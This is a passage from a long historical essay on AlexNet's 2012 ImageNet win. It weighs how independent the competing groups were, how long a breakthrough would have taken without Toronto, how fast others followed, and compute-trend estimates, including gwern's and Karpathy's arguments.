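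Hinton's students brought much of this work to the companies. Dahl took it to Microsoft as an intern, and Google's work began with an internship by Navdeep Jaitly. Both co-wrote the joint paper with Hinton and colleagues, as did Abdel-rahman Mohamed, who had trained the 2009 networks. The company results are good evidence that the method worked, because different engineers tested it on different recordings, but they are much weaker evidence that the companies would have found it without the Toronto group.

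The team from Stanford and Google was partly independent of Hinton's group. Andrew Ng, the senior Stanford author, had trained large networks on graphics cards in 2009, and his group had its own methods for learning from unlabeled data. But Le and colleagues name Hinton's 2006 work on pretraining as an inspiration, and their second author, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, had been Dahl's co-author on the 2010 paper about recognizing speech sounds. Without Hinton's group, this team would probably still have built a large network, though perhaps later or with a different method.

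IDSIA was the most clearly separate of the groups working on images, and it did not need Toronto's pretraining. Yann LeCun's group at New York University was continuing the work he had begun at Bell Laboratories. All three groups read what others published, but reading papers is a weaker kind of dependence than sharing students, because a group that had already chosen its project could usually have continued without any particular paper.

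### How much difference the links make

A simple model shows why it matters whether groups are linked. It is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true rates for ImageNet.

Suppose *k* independent groups are working on a problem, and each succeeds at a rate of *r* per year, so its chance of success on any one day is *r*/365. If the winner had not existed, *k* − 1 groups would have been left, with a combined rate of (*k* − 1) × *r*. The model assumes that earlier work doesn't change a group's chance on the next day. The average wait is then one divided by the combined rate:

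expected further wait = 1 / ((*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.25, each group would need four years on average if it worked alone.

| Groups, including the winner | Combined rate of the others | Average further wait | Chance of no success within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.3 years | 22% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2 years | 37% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 years | 61% |

Suppose a historian counts four groups, but two of the winner's three rivals learned their method from the winner's students. Without the winner, those two would not have been working on the problem either. With only one rival left, the wait would have been four years rather than 1.3. Counting linked groups as separate therefore makes the result look far more inevitable than it was.

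Most links are less complete than that. Speech researchers at Microsoft and IBM were already using small neural networks, and some of them might have tried larger ones without help from Toronto. If the two linked rivals had kept a rate of 0.05 each, the combined rate would have been 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.35, and the average wait 2.9 years.

The links to Hinton's group would matter most if the whole group had been missing. If Krizhevsky alone had skipped ImageNet, the linked groups would have kept most of their chances of success.

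Many of the groups also had cheap graphics cards in common, but these affect the argument differently. IDSIA's cards would have been just as fast without Toronto. In the model, cheaper cards raise *r* for every group at once. Suppose four groups each had a rate of 0.05 before the cards and 0.25 afterwards. Removing one group would leave an average wait of 6.7 years before the cards and 1.3 years after them. A shared cause like this can explain why several groups succeeded at nearly the same time, but it also makes each group easier to replace. It makes the date depend more on Nvidia, but not more on Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton.

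ImageNet's labels were another shared cause. They came from a single team outside Toronto, but anyone could use them, and Google's network did. Other groups could also use dropout and Krizhevsky's code, but both came from Toronto, so in judging independence they belong in the same category as shared people.

Assuming a constant rate probably makes the estimated waits too long, since hardware was improving every year. With one rival left and a constant rate of 0.25, there is an even chance of success within 2.8 years. If the rival's rate started at 0.25 and grew by half each year, the 2.8 years would fall to 1.9. On the other hand, the model assumes that every group is already working on the problem. IDSIA had the skills to train a network on ImageNet but did not enter the contest in 2010, 2011 or 2012, so its rate for this problem may have been well below 0.25.

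### Were these the same discovery?

Success with speech or molecules may be a different discovery from success with photographs. The main speech networks and the Merck networks were not convolutional, and they used features designed by experts rather than raw data such as pixels. Google's network led its rival only narrowly on ImageNet's 10,000 categories, which also suggests that skill at training large networks was not enough.

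But many of the skills carried over. Deng and colleagues report that speech networks, too, learned much faster with rectified linear units, and that dropout controlled the overfitting that came with these units. Dahl and his colleagues used dropout on drug data within months of the publication of dropout. A group that had trained a large speech network already had fast code, suitable hardware and experience with overfitting, though it still needed to write or borrow convolution code to work with photographs. Its success with speech therefore made it more likely to succeed with photographs if it tried, although that success was not a second discovery of AlexNet.

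The similarity is weaker evidence that the breakthrough was inevitable than it seems. The Merck networks avoided overfitting in much the same way as AlexNet, but they came from the same laboratory. The Brno group was clearly separate, but its networks predicted words and had little in common with AlexNet's design. Only the groups at IDSIA and New York University were separate from Toronto and used convolutional networks on images, and neither had published a result on the ImageNet contest.

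The number of groups therefore depends on how broadly one defines the discovery, as it does in other studies of multiple discovery. If the discovery is that neural networks can beat specialized methods on hard problems, then Toronto, Brno, IDSIA, New York University and the team from Stanford and Google all count, though the last counts for somewhat less because of its links. Perhaps two or three groups count if the discovery is that a convolutional network can recognize everyday objects in a large collection of photographs. At a rate of 0.25, the average further wait is one year with five groups and four years with two. Using the same rate for both understates the wait for the narrower discovery, which was harder to make.

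Results from other fields were also unlikely to change vision researchers' minds. *Deep Learning for Computational Chemistry* (2017) reports that even in chemistry, some practitioners were skeptical of the Merck result and the studies that followed it. Dahl and colleagues mention that people in the field often preferred methods that showed which features of a molecule mattered, something a large network does not readily do. Vision reviewers had made a similar complaint about LeCun's work.

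## After the contest: how fast others followed, 2012–2014

In October 2012, Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a European Conference on Computer Vision workshop in Florence. According to Understanding AI, the room was so full that people had to stand. Fei-Fei Li had a baby at home and had planned to skip the event, but she made the twenty-hour journey after seeing the scores. She later wrote that most people in her field had thought of the neural network as a "dusty artifact."

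After the talk, Yann LeCun stood up and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision." He had worked on convolutional networks for more than twenty years, so he was not a neutral judge. Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers weren't convinced.

Jitendra Malik, who was also there, recalls that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about how much the result meant. AlexNet named one object per photograph, and some doubted that the method would help with harder tasks, such as finding every object in a scene. Others suspected that the result was fragile and that no other group could reproduce it. Nobody could rule out the old theoretical worry that training could get stuck at a poor solution.

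Luck with the test photographs does not plausibly explain AlexNet's lead over the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the test set and recalculated each team's error. With 99.9% confidence, AlexNet's error was between 16.0% and 16.8%, and the runner-up's was between 25.7% and 26.7%.

### Testing the doubts

A group at Berkeley reproduced the result within a year. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a network with AlexNet's design. Its first guess was wrong on 42.9% of the photographs, compared with 40.7% for a single Toronto network, probably in large part because they left out AlexNet's random color shifts. They trained the network with an extended version of Krizhevsky's own program, cuda-convnet, so the replication was not fully independent. It showed that other people could get the method to work, but not that they could have built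 it from scratch.

The Berkeley group also tested whether the network had learned anything useful beyond the contest. They froze its weights, fed it photographs from Caltech-101 and trained a simple classifier on the outputs of one of its last layers. With 30 training images per category, this classifier classified 86.9% of the test images correctly. The best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features, scored 84.3%, and a two-layer convolutional network trained without ImageNet scored 65.5%. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University reported in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that their ImageNet network also beat the best published results on Caltech-101 and its larger successor, Caltech-256.

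Object detection was the harder test. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes a vigorous debate at a workshop in Florence about whether the ImageNet result would carry over to PASCAL VOC, the benchmark Malik had first suggested to Hinton. Malik co-wrote the paper, which appeared thirteen months after the workshop.

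In the PASCAL VOC detection task, a program must draw a box around every object from 20 categories. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. The score, average precision, also depends on the confidence the program assigns to each box. Suppose the test photographs contain two dogs, and the three "dog" boxes with the highest confidence are, in order, right, wrong and right. The share of boxes that are correct so far is 1 at the first dog and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision for dogs is 0.83, or 83%. The final score is the mean over all categories.

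The Berkeley system, R-CNN, works in four steps:

1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 × 227 pixels and feeds it to a network with AlexNet's design, which turns it into 4,096 numbers.
3. A linear classifier for each category scores the region from those numbers.
4. When two boxes for the same category overlap heavily, R-CNN keeps only the one with the higher score.

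PASCAL VOC had too few labeled objects to train such a large network, so Girshick and colleagues first trained it on the ImageNet contest's photographs. They then replaced its 1,000 outputs with 21, one for each of PASCAL VOC's 20 categories and one for background, and continued training on regions of PASCAL VOC images. They used a tenth of the original learning rate to preserve what the network had already learned. This second round raised the score by eight points.

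| System, tested on PASCAL VOC 2010 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Deformable part models, a popular older method | 33.4% |
| Amsterdam system, with the same region proposals as R-CNN | 35.1% |
| Previous leader | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with a final correction of the boxes | 53.7% |

The fairest comparison is with the Amsterdam system, which described each region with about 360,000 numbers computed from hand-designed features. Without the box correction, R-CNN led it by 15.1 points. The lead came from both the network's design and the 1.2 million additional photographs from which R-CNN had learned its features. The Amsterdam system could not learn from photographs in this way because its features were designed by hand.

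R-CNN largely removed the doubt about harder tasks, but other attempts to detect objects with networks had gone badly. When ImageNet added a detection contest in 2013, Toronto's own entry scored 11.5%. The winner, from Amsterdam, scored 22.6% with hand-designed color features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. R-CNN later reached 31.4% on the same test. A good network was not enough for detection, and Girshick and colleagues had to find a way to apply it.

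No proof ever settled the theoretical worry, but Malik considers the practical evidence compelling because students and company researchers kept getting good results from the same kind of training in many settings.

### The 2013 and 2014 contests

Twenty-four teams entered the ImageNet contest in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of entries that year used deep convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all of the 36 teams did. The number of entries rose from 35 in 2010 to 81 in 2013 and 123 in 2014, according to Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng's slides *Where have we been?* (2017).

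| Top-5 error | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 16.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Oxford | 27.0% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% | 14.3% | 12.1% |
| University of Tokyo | 26.2% | 24.4% | 18.3% |

Nine of the 18 teams that entered the main task in 2013 beat AlexNet's error rate of 16.4%. One was Andrew Howard, a consultant working alone, with 13.6%. Clarifai, a company Zeiler had founded, won by averaging several large networks. Google won in 2014 with an error rate not far above the 5.1% that Li and Deng give for a person.

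Some experienced teams were slow to catch up. Tokyo, the runner-up in 2012, improved by less than two percentage points in 2013 and was still behind AlexNet in 2014. Berkeley had copied AlexNet's design closely, but its 2013 entry had an error of 19.2%.

### Shared code and the sale to Google

Krizhevsky's public program, cuda-convnet, needed an Nvidia graphics card. Donahue and colleagues released their program and the weights of a trained network, so anyone who only wanted to use a trained network no longer needed the card. An ordinary eight-core computer could process about 40 images a second, or roughly 3.5 million a day.

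Berkeley's next program, Caffe, came out at the end of 2013 and also made training easier. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Caffe* as free to use and modify, with trained networks included. It could process more than 40 million images a day on one graphics card. Oxford built its 2014 entry on Caffe, and R-CNN also used it.

Companies responded even faster than most researchers. *Who's who of deep learning*, a set of University of Washington slides, dates the founding of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's company to December 2012, two months after Florence. They founded it so that a large technology company would buy it and hire all three. According to Understanding AI, Google bought it within months for $44 million, almost $15 million per person.

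The price suggests that Google expected the three men's skills to be worth far more than their contest win, since it could have downloaded cuda-convnet for free and most of the method was in the published paper. Google also had reasons besides the contest to pay so much. Hinton's students had already helped it improve its speech recognition, and it had trained its own very large network on ImageNet. The sale is good evidence that neural network researchers had become valuable by early 2013, but weaker evidence that AlexNet alone was the reason.

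Google also attracted people from the other leading groups. Its winning team in 2014 included Pierre Sermanet, who had competed for New York University the year before, and Yangqing Jia, who had created Caffe at Berkeley.

### Who could have done it without Toronto

Suppose Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had never trained a network on ImageNet, but Hinton's group had still helped with speech recognition and published dropout in July 2012. The best error in that year's contest would have been 26.2%, slightly worse than the 25.8% of 2011. Four other groups had much of what they needed to achieve a lower error.

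| Group | Networks by 2012 | Hardware | Use of ImageNet by 2012 | First contest result with a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | Convolutional, for traffic signs | Graphics cards | No contest entry | 13.5% and 14.2% in 2013 |
| Google | Deep, with separate weights at each position | 16,000 processor cores | Full collection, but no contest entry | 6.7% in 2014 |
| Microsoft | Deep, for speech; convolutional, for handwriting | Graphics cards | No contest entry | 16.1% in 2013, with the Harbin Institute of Technology |
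| IDSIA | Convolutional, for many kinds of image | A computer with four graphics cards | No contest entry | None by 2014 |

New York University was the strongest candidate. Russakovsky and colleagues write that Zeiler trained his winning networks on a graphics card following work he had published in 2011, so the group did not depend on Krizhevsky's program for speed. LeCun also had a strong motive. In 2009, his group's two-layer network got only 65.5% right on Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category. ImageNet had many more, and it gave him a chance to answer the reviewers who had rejected his work for using neural networks.

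It is unclear why LeCun's group did not enter in 2012. In Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, LeCun credits the Toronto team with "a very efficient implementation" of convolutional networks on graphics cards, which allowed them to train a large one on ImageNet. This suggests he saw fast code as an important part of Toronto's achievement. His own group may have had slower code, or nobody willing to spend a year improving it.

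Google had the most computing power, had already trained on ImageNet's labels, and had an obvious commercial use for better image recognition. Its researchers still needed to share weights between positions and to control overfitting. They had no need to win a public contest, so Google might have reached AlexNet's accuracy without telling anyone for a while.

At Microsoft, different people had worked on convolutional networks and on speech. Someone would have had to combine their experience and apply it to photographs. The company's 2013 entry, which was barely better than AlexNet, shows that it could do this once others had demonstrated that the method worked.

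IDSIA was probably not about to try ImageNet in 2012, even though its record in image contests, the best of any group, makes it look like the natural replacement. Whatever its reasons, it stayed out of the ImageNet contest in 2013 and 2014, when everyone knew that a convolutional network could win. In 2013 it was still competing in Chinese handwriting recognition.

### Easy to copy or about to be found?

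Copying a public success is much easier than achieving it first. This is the main objection to treating the speed of the followers as evidence that the result was about to happen anyway. By 2013 the other teams had Toronto's paper and code, and they knew that the method worked.

That last piece of knowledge may have been the most valuable. Suppose a student in 2011 thinks there is a 20% chance that a neural network can win on ImageNet, and that even if it can, each week-long training run has only a 20% chance of showing it. After five bad runs, the student's estimate should fall to

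0.2 × 0.8⁵ / (0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8) ≈ 7.6%

and giving up would be sensible. After Florence, the same five failures would mean only that the student had made a mistake somewhere, and the reasonable response would be to look for it.

The 2013 results support the objection. If experience from before 2012 had been decisive, New York University should have finished far ahead of the newcomers. Its two entries had error rates of 13.5% and 14.2%, while the National University of Singapore had 13.0% and Adobe, working with the University of Illinois, had 15.2%. Singapore and Adobe both named the Toronto paper as the main basis for their work. Zeiler's company did win by a clear margin, but his networks also used dropout. In the organizers' list for 2014, several teams cite the Toronto paper, and only one, from the University of Warwick, cites Schmidhuber's group.

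Several groups, including IDSIA and Microsoft, already had working networks on graphics cards before anyone could copy AlexNet, so they did not need it to show them that large networks were practical. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody else could have built something like AlexNet, but it is little evidence of whether they were going to try. All of these groups could have downloaded ImageNet's photographs in 2010, 2011 or 2012, and none entered the contest.

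The evidence from before October 2012 should therefore count for much more than the many entries in 2013. That earlier evidence leaves two groups. New York University had both the right experience and a strong motive, and Google had enormous resources and a related project.

### How long the delay might have been

The estimates below are for a scenario in which the Toronto group never worked on ImageNet. They are judgments, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably choose different numbers.

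| Event | Likely delay |
|---|---|
| A network matches AlexNet's accuracy | 1 to 2 years |
| Most vision researchers switch to neural networks | 1 to 4 years |
| Money and talent pour into neural networks | 0 to 2 years |

Suppose that in any given year New York University had a 35% chance of matching AlexNet's accuracy, Google 20%, Microsoft and IDSIA 10% each, and all other groups together 15%. If these chances are independent, the probability that nobody succeeds within a year is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 36%. The probability that somebody would have matched AlexNet is then 64% by the autumn of 2013 and 87% a year later. If the objection about copying is right and each chance should be half as large, these probabilities fall to 38% and 62%, and the probability of a delay of three years or more is about 24%.

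A delay much shorter than a year is also unlikely, because Krizhevsky spent about a year on the network even though he started with a fast program. At that pace, a group that began in the autumn of 2012 would have been ready for the 2013 contest.

If Toronto had merely skipped the contest, the delay would probably have been under a year, because other teams could have built on the ImageNet network that Hinton's group had described in July 2012. If Hinton's group had never existed, a delay of two to four years seems more likely, because its earlier methods and speech work would also have been missing.

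Without AlexNet's ten-point lead, vision researchers could have taken longer to persuade, because a series of smaller wins would have been easier to dismiss. Even with that lead, another year passed before R-CNN showed that networks could locate objects as well as classify them. R-CNN relied on a network trained on ImageNet, so it would also have been delayed if such networks had come later.

Dotan and Milli give another reason to expect a longer delay, arguing that the rise of deep learning reinforced itself. Researchers who adopted neural networks wrote software for them, built larger datasets and paid more attention to tests with plenty of data and computing power, where neural networks do best. A modest first win might have started this process slowly. But Li and Deng's slides show that the PASCAL VOC contest ended in 2012. ImageNet was therefore likely to become the field's main contest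 even without AlexNet, so a later win there would have been hard to ignore.

The boom probably depended least on Toronto's entry, because the speech results had already given Google, Microsoft and IBM reasons to hire researchers and buy hardware. Without AlexNet, however, their managers might have seen neural networks only as a tool for speech. Hsu notes that success with images suggested deep learning might be a general-purpose method, which would justify much more investment. A boom limited to speech could have started at the same time but stayed small until a neural network won an image-recognition contest.

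## Was it early or late? Estimates made since 2018

The simplest way to measure how early AlexNet was is to compare it with the earlier winners of the same contest. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden jumps in many technologies, did this in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. It found that AlexNet was three, four or six years ahead of previous progress, depending on the scale.

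### The error trend

The figures can be recomputed from the winning error rates, which were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The error fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012, when AlexNet won. At the 2011 rate, a 9.4-point drop would have taken 3.9 years. AlexNet achieved it in one year, which put it 2.9 years ahead.

| Scale | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Years of progress in the last step | Years ahead |
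|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 3.34 | 3.25 | 2.80 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake | 3.55 | 3.88 | 6.10 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts doubts that error rates fall in a straight line, because going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%. A straight line on the logarithmic scale means the error falls by the same fraction each year. The 2011 winner cut the error by 8.5%, and cutting it by the same fraction every year would have brought it to about 16.5% in 2016, four years after AlexNet. The last scale is one divided by the error rate, where a straight line means the number of photographs per mistake grows by the same amount each year.

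Two earlier contests are too few to determine which scale is right, because a line fits any two points perfectly. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous." The result is also very sensitive to small changes in the error rates. If the 2010 winner's error rate had been 27.2% instead of 28.2%, AlexNet would have been 5.7 years ahead on the plain error scale. At 29.2%, it would have been 1.8 years ahead.

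The choice of teams affects the estimate even more. Xerox entered in both years and cut its error from 33.6% to 25.8%. If it had improved by another 7.8 points in 2012, it would have reached 18.0%, and AlexNet would have been about ten weeks ahead. But the best 2012 entry without a neural network had a 26.2% error, so the older methods had improved by only one point a year over two years. At that rate, AlexNet was almost ten years ahead. The organizers also changed some of the categories each year, which may account for part of these differences. The trend therefore supports the claim that AlexNet was ahead of the other methods, but it gives almost no idea of how many years ahead.

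### AlexNet's compute and the older trend

Training compute has a much longer record. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 well-known systems from 1952 on. Before 2010 it doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010 it doubled about every six months. The pre-2010 estimate is based on only 19 systems, and the doubling time could plausibly be from 17 to 29 months.

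The deep learning era is usually dated from AlexNet, but Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. They argue that by then researchers commonly trained large models on graphics cards, and a few deep networks were already setting records, including IDSIA's on digits and Mikolov's on language. Speech researchers also increasingly accepted deep networks between 2009 and early 2012. The compute data don't settle the date, because the growth rate in the deep learning era is almost the same whether the era starts in 2010 or 2012.

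The claim that graphics cards were already common is questionable. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier study of the same trends, calls their use in machine learning uncommon before 2012. Only a few groups had trained neural networks on them by 2010. The case for 2010 is stronger if the date marks when the method worked rather than when the field adopted it.

OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways. The first counts operations:

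1.2 million photographs × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiplications × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷

The 2 is there because each multiplication comes with an addition. The 3 is there because backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as calculating the network's scores, so training on a photograph takes about three times as much as classifying it. OpenAI gives the result as 4.7 × 10¹⁷, presumably from less rounded numbers.

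The second way starts from the hardware. Each GTX 580 could do 1.58 trillion operations a second at its peak. OpenAI assumes that the program used a third of that:

2 cards × 1.58 trillion × 475,200 seconds (5.5 days) × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷

*AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, arrives at 6.5 × 10¹⁷ by assuming a billion multiplications per photograph. The difference from OpenAI's estimate hardly matters, since OpenAI aims only to be within a factor of two or three.

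By 2010 the older trend had reached about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per system. At the same pace, it would have reached 6 × 10¹⁴ by the autumn of 2012. AlexNet used about 800 times that many operations, a level the older trend would not have reached until 2029. If the older trend runs through 2011, it includes some of the first deep networks, and AlexNet's lead shrinks from 17 years to 11. AlexNet was also about 20 months ahead of the faster trend that began in 2010.

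AlexNet did not necessarily need hardware ahead of its time, even though these leads look enormous. OpenAI attributes the slow growth before 2012 to both hardware limits and researchers' "willingness to spend on scaling up experiments." A rough calculation shows how much this willingness mattered. According to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a quad-core processor of the time peaked at about 200 billion operations a second. At 17% of that speed, OpenAI's usual assumption for ordinary processors, the 6 × 10¹⁴ operations of the older trend would have taken about five hours.

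So in 2012 a system that followed the older trend needed only an afternoon on a desktop computer. AlexNet's two graphics cards were about 30 times as fast as the desktop's processor and ran for about 27 times as long, which accounts for the factor of 800. Both the cards and the days of training were within reach of an ordinary laboratory.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, estimated the largest training run that someone with unlimited money could have done in 2012. They simulated three months of training on as many GTX 580s as could work together efficiently. The simulated run used 16 million cards, costing about $5 billion, and performed 10²⁶ operations, some 200 million times AlexNet's total. The simulation assumes ideal conditions and guesses some of the card's specifications. Even if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the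 chips of 2012 could have supported a far larger training run than AlexNet's.

### The same run on older machines

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how long AlexNet would have taken on earlier hardware. The 2009 row below uses the peak speed of the GTX 275, the card in the Innsbruck group's €900 computer. The 2006 and 2008 rows assume that cards doubled in speed every two years until 2009, the rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists for Moore's law. The last row assumes a supercomputer that could do a trillion operations a second, as the fastest could from about 1997, and a program that used 17% of that speed.

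| Hardware | Combined peak speed, billions of operations per second | One run | 65 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580s, as in 2012 | 3,160 | 5.5 days | 1 year |
| Two GTX 275s, 2009 | 2,020 | 9 days | 1.5 years |
| Two cards from 2008 (estimate) | 1,430 | 12 days | 2.2 years |
| Two cards from 2006 (estimate) | 710 | 24 days | 4.3 years |
| Supercomputer, late 1990s | 1,000 | 32 days | 5.7 years |

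The estimates for older cards are probably too optimistic. DanNet's program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on a GTX 285 from 2009. If AlexNet had slowed down as much on the older cards, a run would have taken 11 to 17 days in 2009 and one to one and a half months in 2006. Cards may also have improved faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI lists "Huang's law," a doubling every 1.08 years, and at that rate the 2006 run would have taken about two months. Programmers also didn't have CUDA until 2007.

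Memory would have been a problem too. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 MB at four bytes each. The program also has to store the slope and the previous change for every weight, which brings the total to 720 MB. The outputs of 650,000 units for 128 photographs take another 333 MB, and the error signals take the same amount. The minimum is therefore about 1.4 GB, and Krizhevsky's program evidently needed much more, since the network did not fit on one 3 GB card.

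If the older cards had 1 GB each, the team would have needed more of them or a smaller network. Processing 32 photographs at a time instead of 128 would have saved about 500 MB. The memory limit would have been inconvenient, but a smaller network could still have won, as the Toronto group's one-card network of July 2012 suggests. OpenAI estimates that training that network took 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than half as many as AlexNet. Based on peak speed, one GTX 275 could have done the same work in a little over six days.

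The supercomputer row is the least realistic. ImageNet did not exist in the late 1990s, and the United States had built ASCI Red, the fastest machine of that time, to simulate nuclear weapons. To train AlexNet in 32 days, its thousands of processors would have had to divide up 128 photographs and combine their changes to 60 million weights every 3.3 seconds. If this coordination had cut the usable share of the machine's speed from 17% to 5%, the run would have taken three and a half months.

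Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even if the data had been available earlier, a lack of computing power would have held neural networks back. That is right about the 1990s, when the training run would have needed a month on the world's fastest computer, and no vision laboratory would have been given that much time on it. The argument is much less convincing for 2009, when the same run would have needed two gaming graphics cards for a week or two.

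The last column of the table matters more than the time for a single run, because Krizhevsky spent about a year, or some 65 runs, adjusting his network. With cards from 2006, the same search would have taken more than four years, about as long as a doctorate. The published figure for AlexNet leaves out most of the computing used to develop it. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the Sevilla study, explains that its estimates cover only the final training run because researchers rarely report the rest.

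### Did cheap failures set the date?

This difference between one run and many is central to an argument by a pseudonymous writer, gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. He had followed AI for years and wanted to know why he and nearly everyone else had been wrong to ignore neural networks. His argument has five steps:

1. With the right techniques, someone could have built impressive neural networks on supercomputers years before gaming cards were fast enough, and their success would have attracted money for more.
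2. Nobody could find the right techniques without first running many networks that failed.
3. Nobody would pay for a long series of failures on expensive machines, especially for a method with a poor record.
4. The record was poor because small experiments favor other methods. When computers are slow and data is scarce, a researcher gets better results by building in human knowledge, as vision researchers did with SIFT features. Methods that improve most with scale look worst at the start, so they lose funding and go on looking bad.
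5. The trap opens only when hardware is so cheap that someone with almost no funding can afford all the failures. By then the hardware is more than good enough for a success, so progress seems to come out of nowhere.

If this is right, the price of computing determined when the breakthrough came, and better ideas would have changed little. gwern thinks that inventing backpropagation in the 1950s would hardly have mattered, because computers could not yet run networks large enough to benefit. He sees no plausible way neural networks could have won in the 1970s.

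AlexNet's costs fit the argument well. Two $500 graphics cards used for 65 runs cost about $15 a run, plus electricity. At that price, a student could afford dozens of failures without asking anyone's permission. A supercomputer center would have wanted a reason to expect success before granting even one month of computing time.

The record of neural networks on graphics cards from 2005 to 2010 also supports much of this argument. In 2005 and 2006, when a card was barely faster than a well-programmed processor, there was little progress. Within two years of the release of much faster cards in 2009, IDSIA was setting records and winning contests. The big improvement came soon after failed experiments became cheap, and it came from a group without a large budget, as the argument implies.

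Two later events support the second step. Because training was too slow for speech researchers to run enough experiments, they took years to find out that they did not need pretraining. Google made one attempt using 16,000 processor cores and did not find what Krizhevsky found by running many experiments that each needed less computing power.

The argument explains why nobody matched AlexNet in 2003, but it is weaker for the years from 2009 to 2012. By 2009 several groups had fast graphics cards and used them on digits, toys or unlabeled images. Something other than the cost of failure kept them from trying a million labeled photographs. Plausible reasons include the work of preparing a large dataset, the low standing of neural networks in computer vision, and chance. Of these, only the low standing of neural networks is part of gwern's trap.

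His account of data does not fit the history either. He expects successful networks to come first and justify building large datasets. But Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2007, for reasons of her own, when neural networks had no notable success with photographs. If she had waited for such a success, the delay would have been longer.

Some useful experiments were also feasible earlier than the argument suggests. For example, researchers could probably have trained the small speech network by the mid-2000s, but they assumed it would not work. gwern could fairly reply that the trap produced this belief, but that would make the argument harder to test, since almost any neglected experiment would then count in its favor.

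### Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reconstructed LeCun's 1989 zip-code reader, a neural network, to find out how much better it could have been if its builders had known later methods. It had only 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 digits. The original digits are lost, so Karpathy used digits from MNIST, shrunk to the same size. Training took about 90 seconds on his laptop, compared with three days on a workstation in 1989.

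He then added later methods one at a time:

| Network | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| Original, as reported in 1989 | 102 |
| Karpathy's reconstruction | 82 |
| With a newer measure of error | 87 |
| And a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 |
| And random shifts of the training digits by up to one pixel | 43 |
| And dropout with rectified linear units | 32 |
| And about seven times as many training digits | 24 |

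The later methods alone cut the mistakes by about 60%, from 82 to 32, and seven times as much data alone cut them to 54. So both would have helped in 1989, but the better methods would have helped more than that increase in data.

Shifting the digits removed 29 of the 50 mistakes eliminated by changes in method, and LeCun's group was already training on distorted digits by 1998. Dropout and rectified linear units together removed another 11. They mattered much more in AlexNet, which had about 6,000 times as many weights and was therefore far more prone to overfitting.

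With these improvements, the final network needed almost four times as much training on the original digits, so in 1989 each run would have taken nearly 12 days instead of three. Karpathy could test an idea in minutes, and several of his ideas did not help. Someone in 1989 who tried ten ideas at 12 days each would have needed four months, without knowing in advance that any of them would work. This fits gwern's claim about failures, although the experiment used digits, not photographs.

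Karpathy concluded that further progress in 1989 would have required a larger network and therefore a bigger computer. He applies the same view to AlexNet in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, a post to a forum on the study of progress. He writes that LeCun would have recognized AlexNet's design and training method in 1989, so most of the credit should go to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to the people who built image search, Mechanical Turk and CUDA. He credits Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton with the "final assembly." He could not think of any single thing that would have produced AlexNet ten years earlier.

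A reply to the post draws a parallel with James Watt's improved steam engine, an eighteenth-century design that was ready before the tools for building it were. Watt could not get the engine to work reliably because steam leaked around the piston. John Wilkinson solved the problem by making the cylinders with a precise boring method he had developed for cannon.

Other accounts also stress what came from outside neural network research. Understanding AI singles out ImageNet and CUDA as indispensable, and Hsu writes that with enough data and computing power, "the time was ripe" by 2012. These accounts explain well why AlexNet did not come in 2002, but not as well why it came in 2012 rather than 2010, when all the parts on Karpathy's list were available and several groups could have assembled them. Describing the work as "final assembly" also understates the importance of dropout, which the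 Toronto group had to invent.

### How much hindsight lowers the bar

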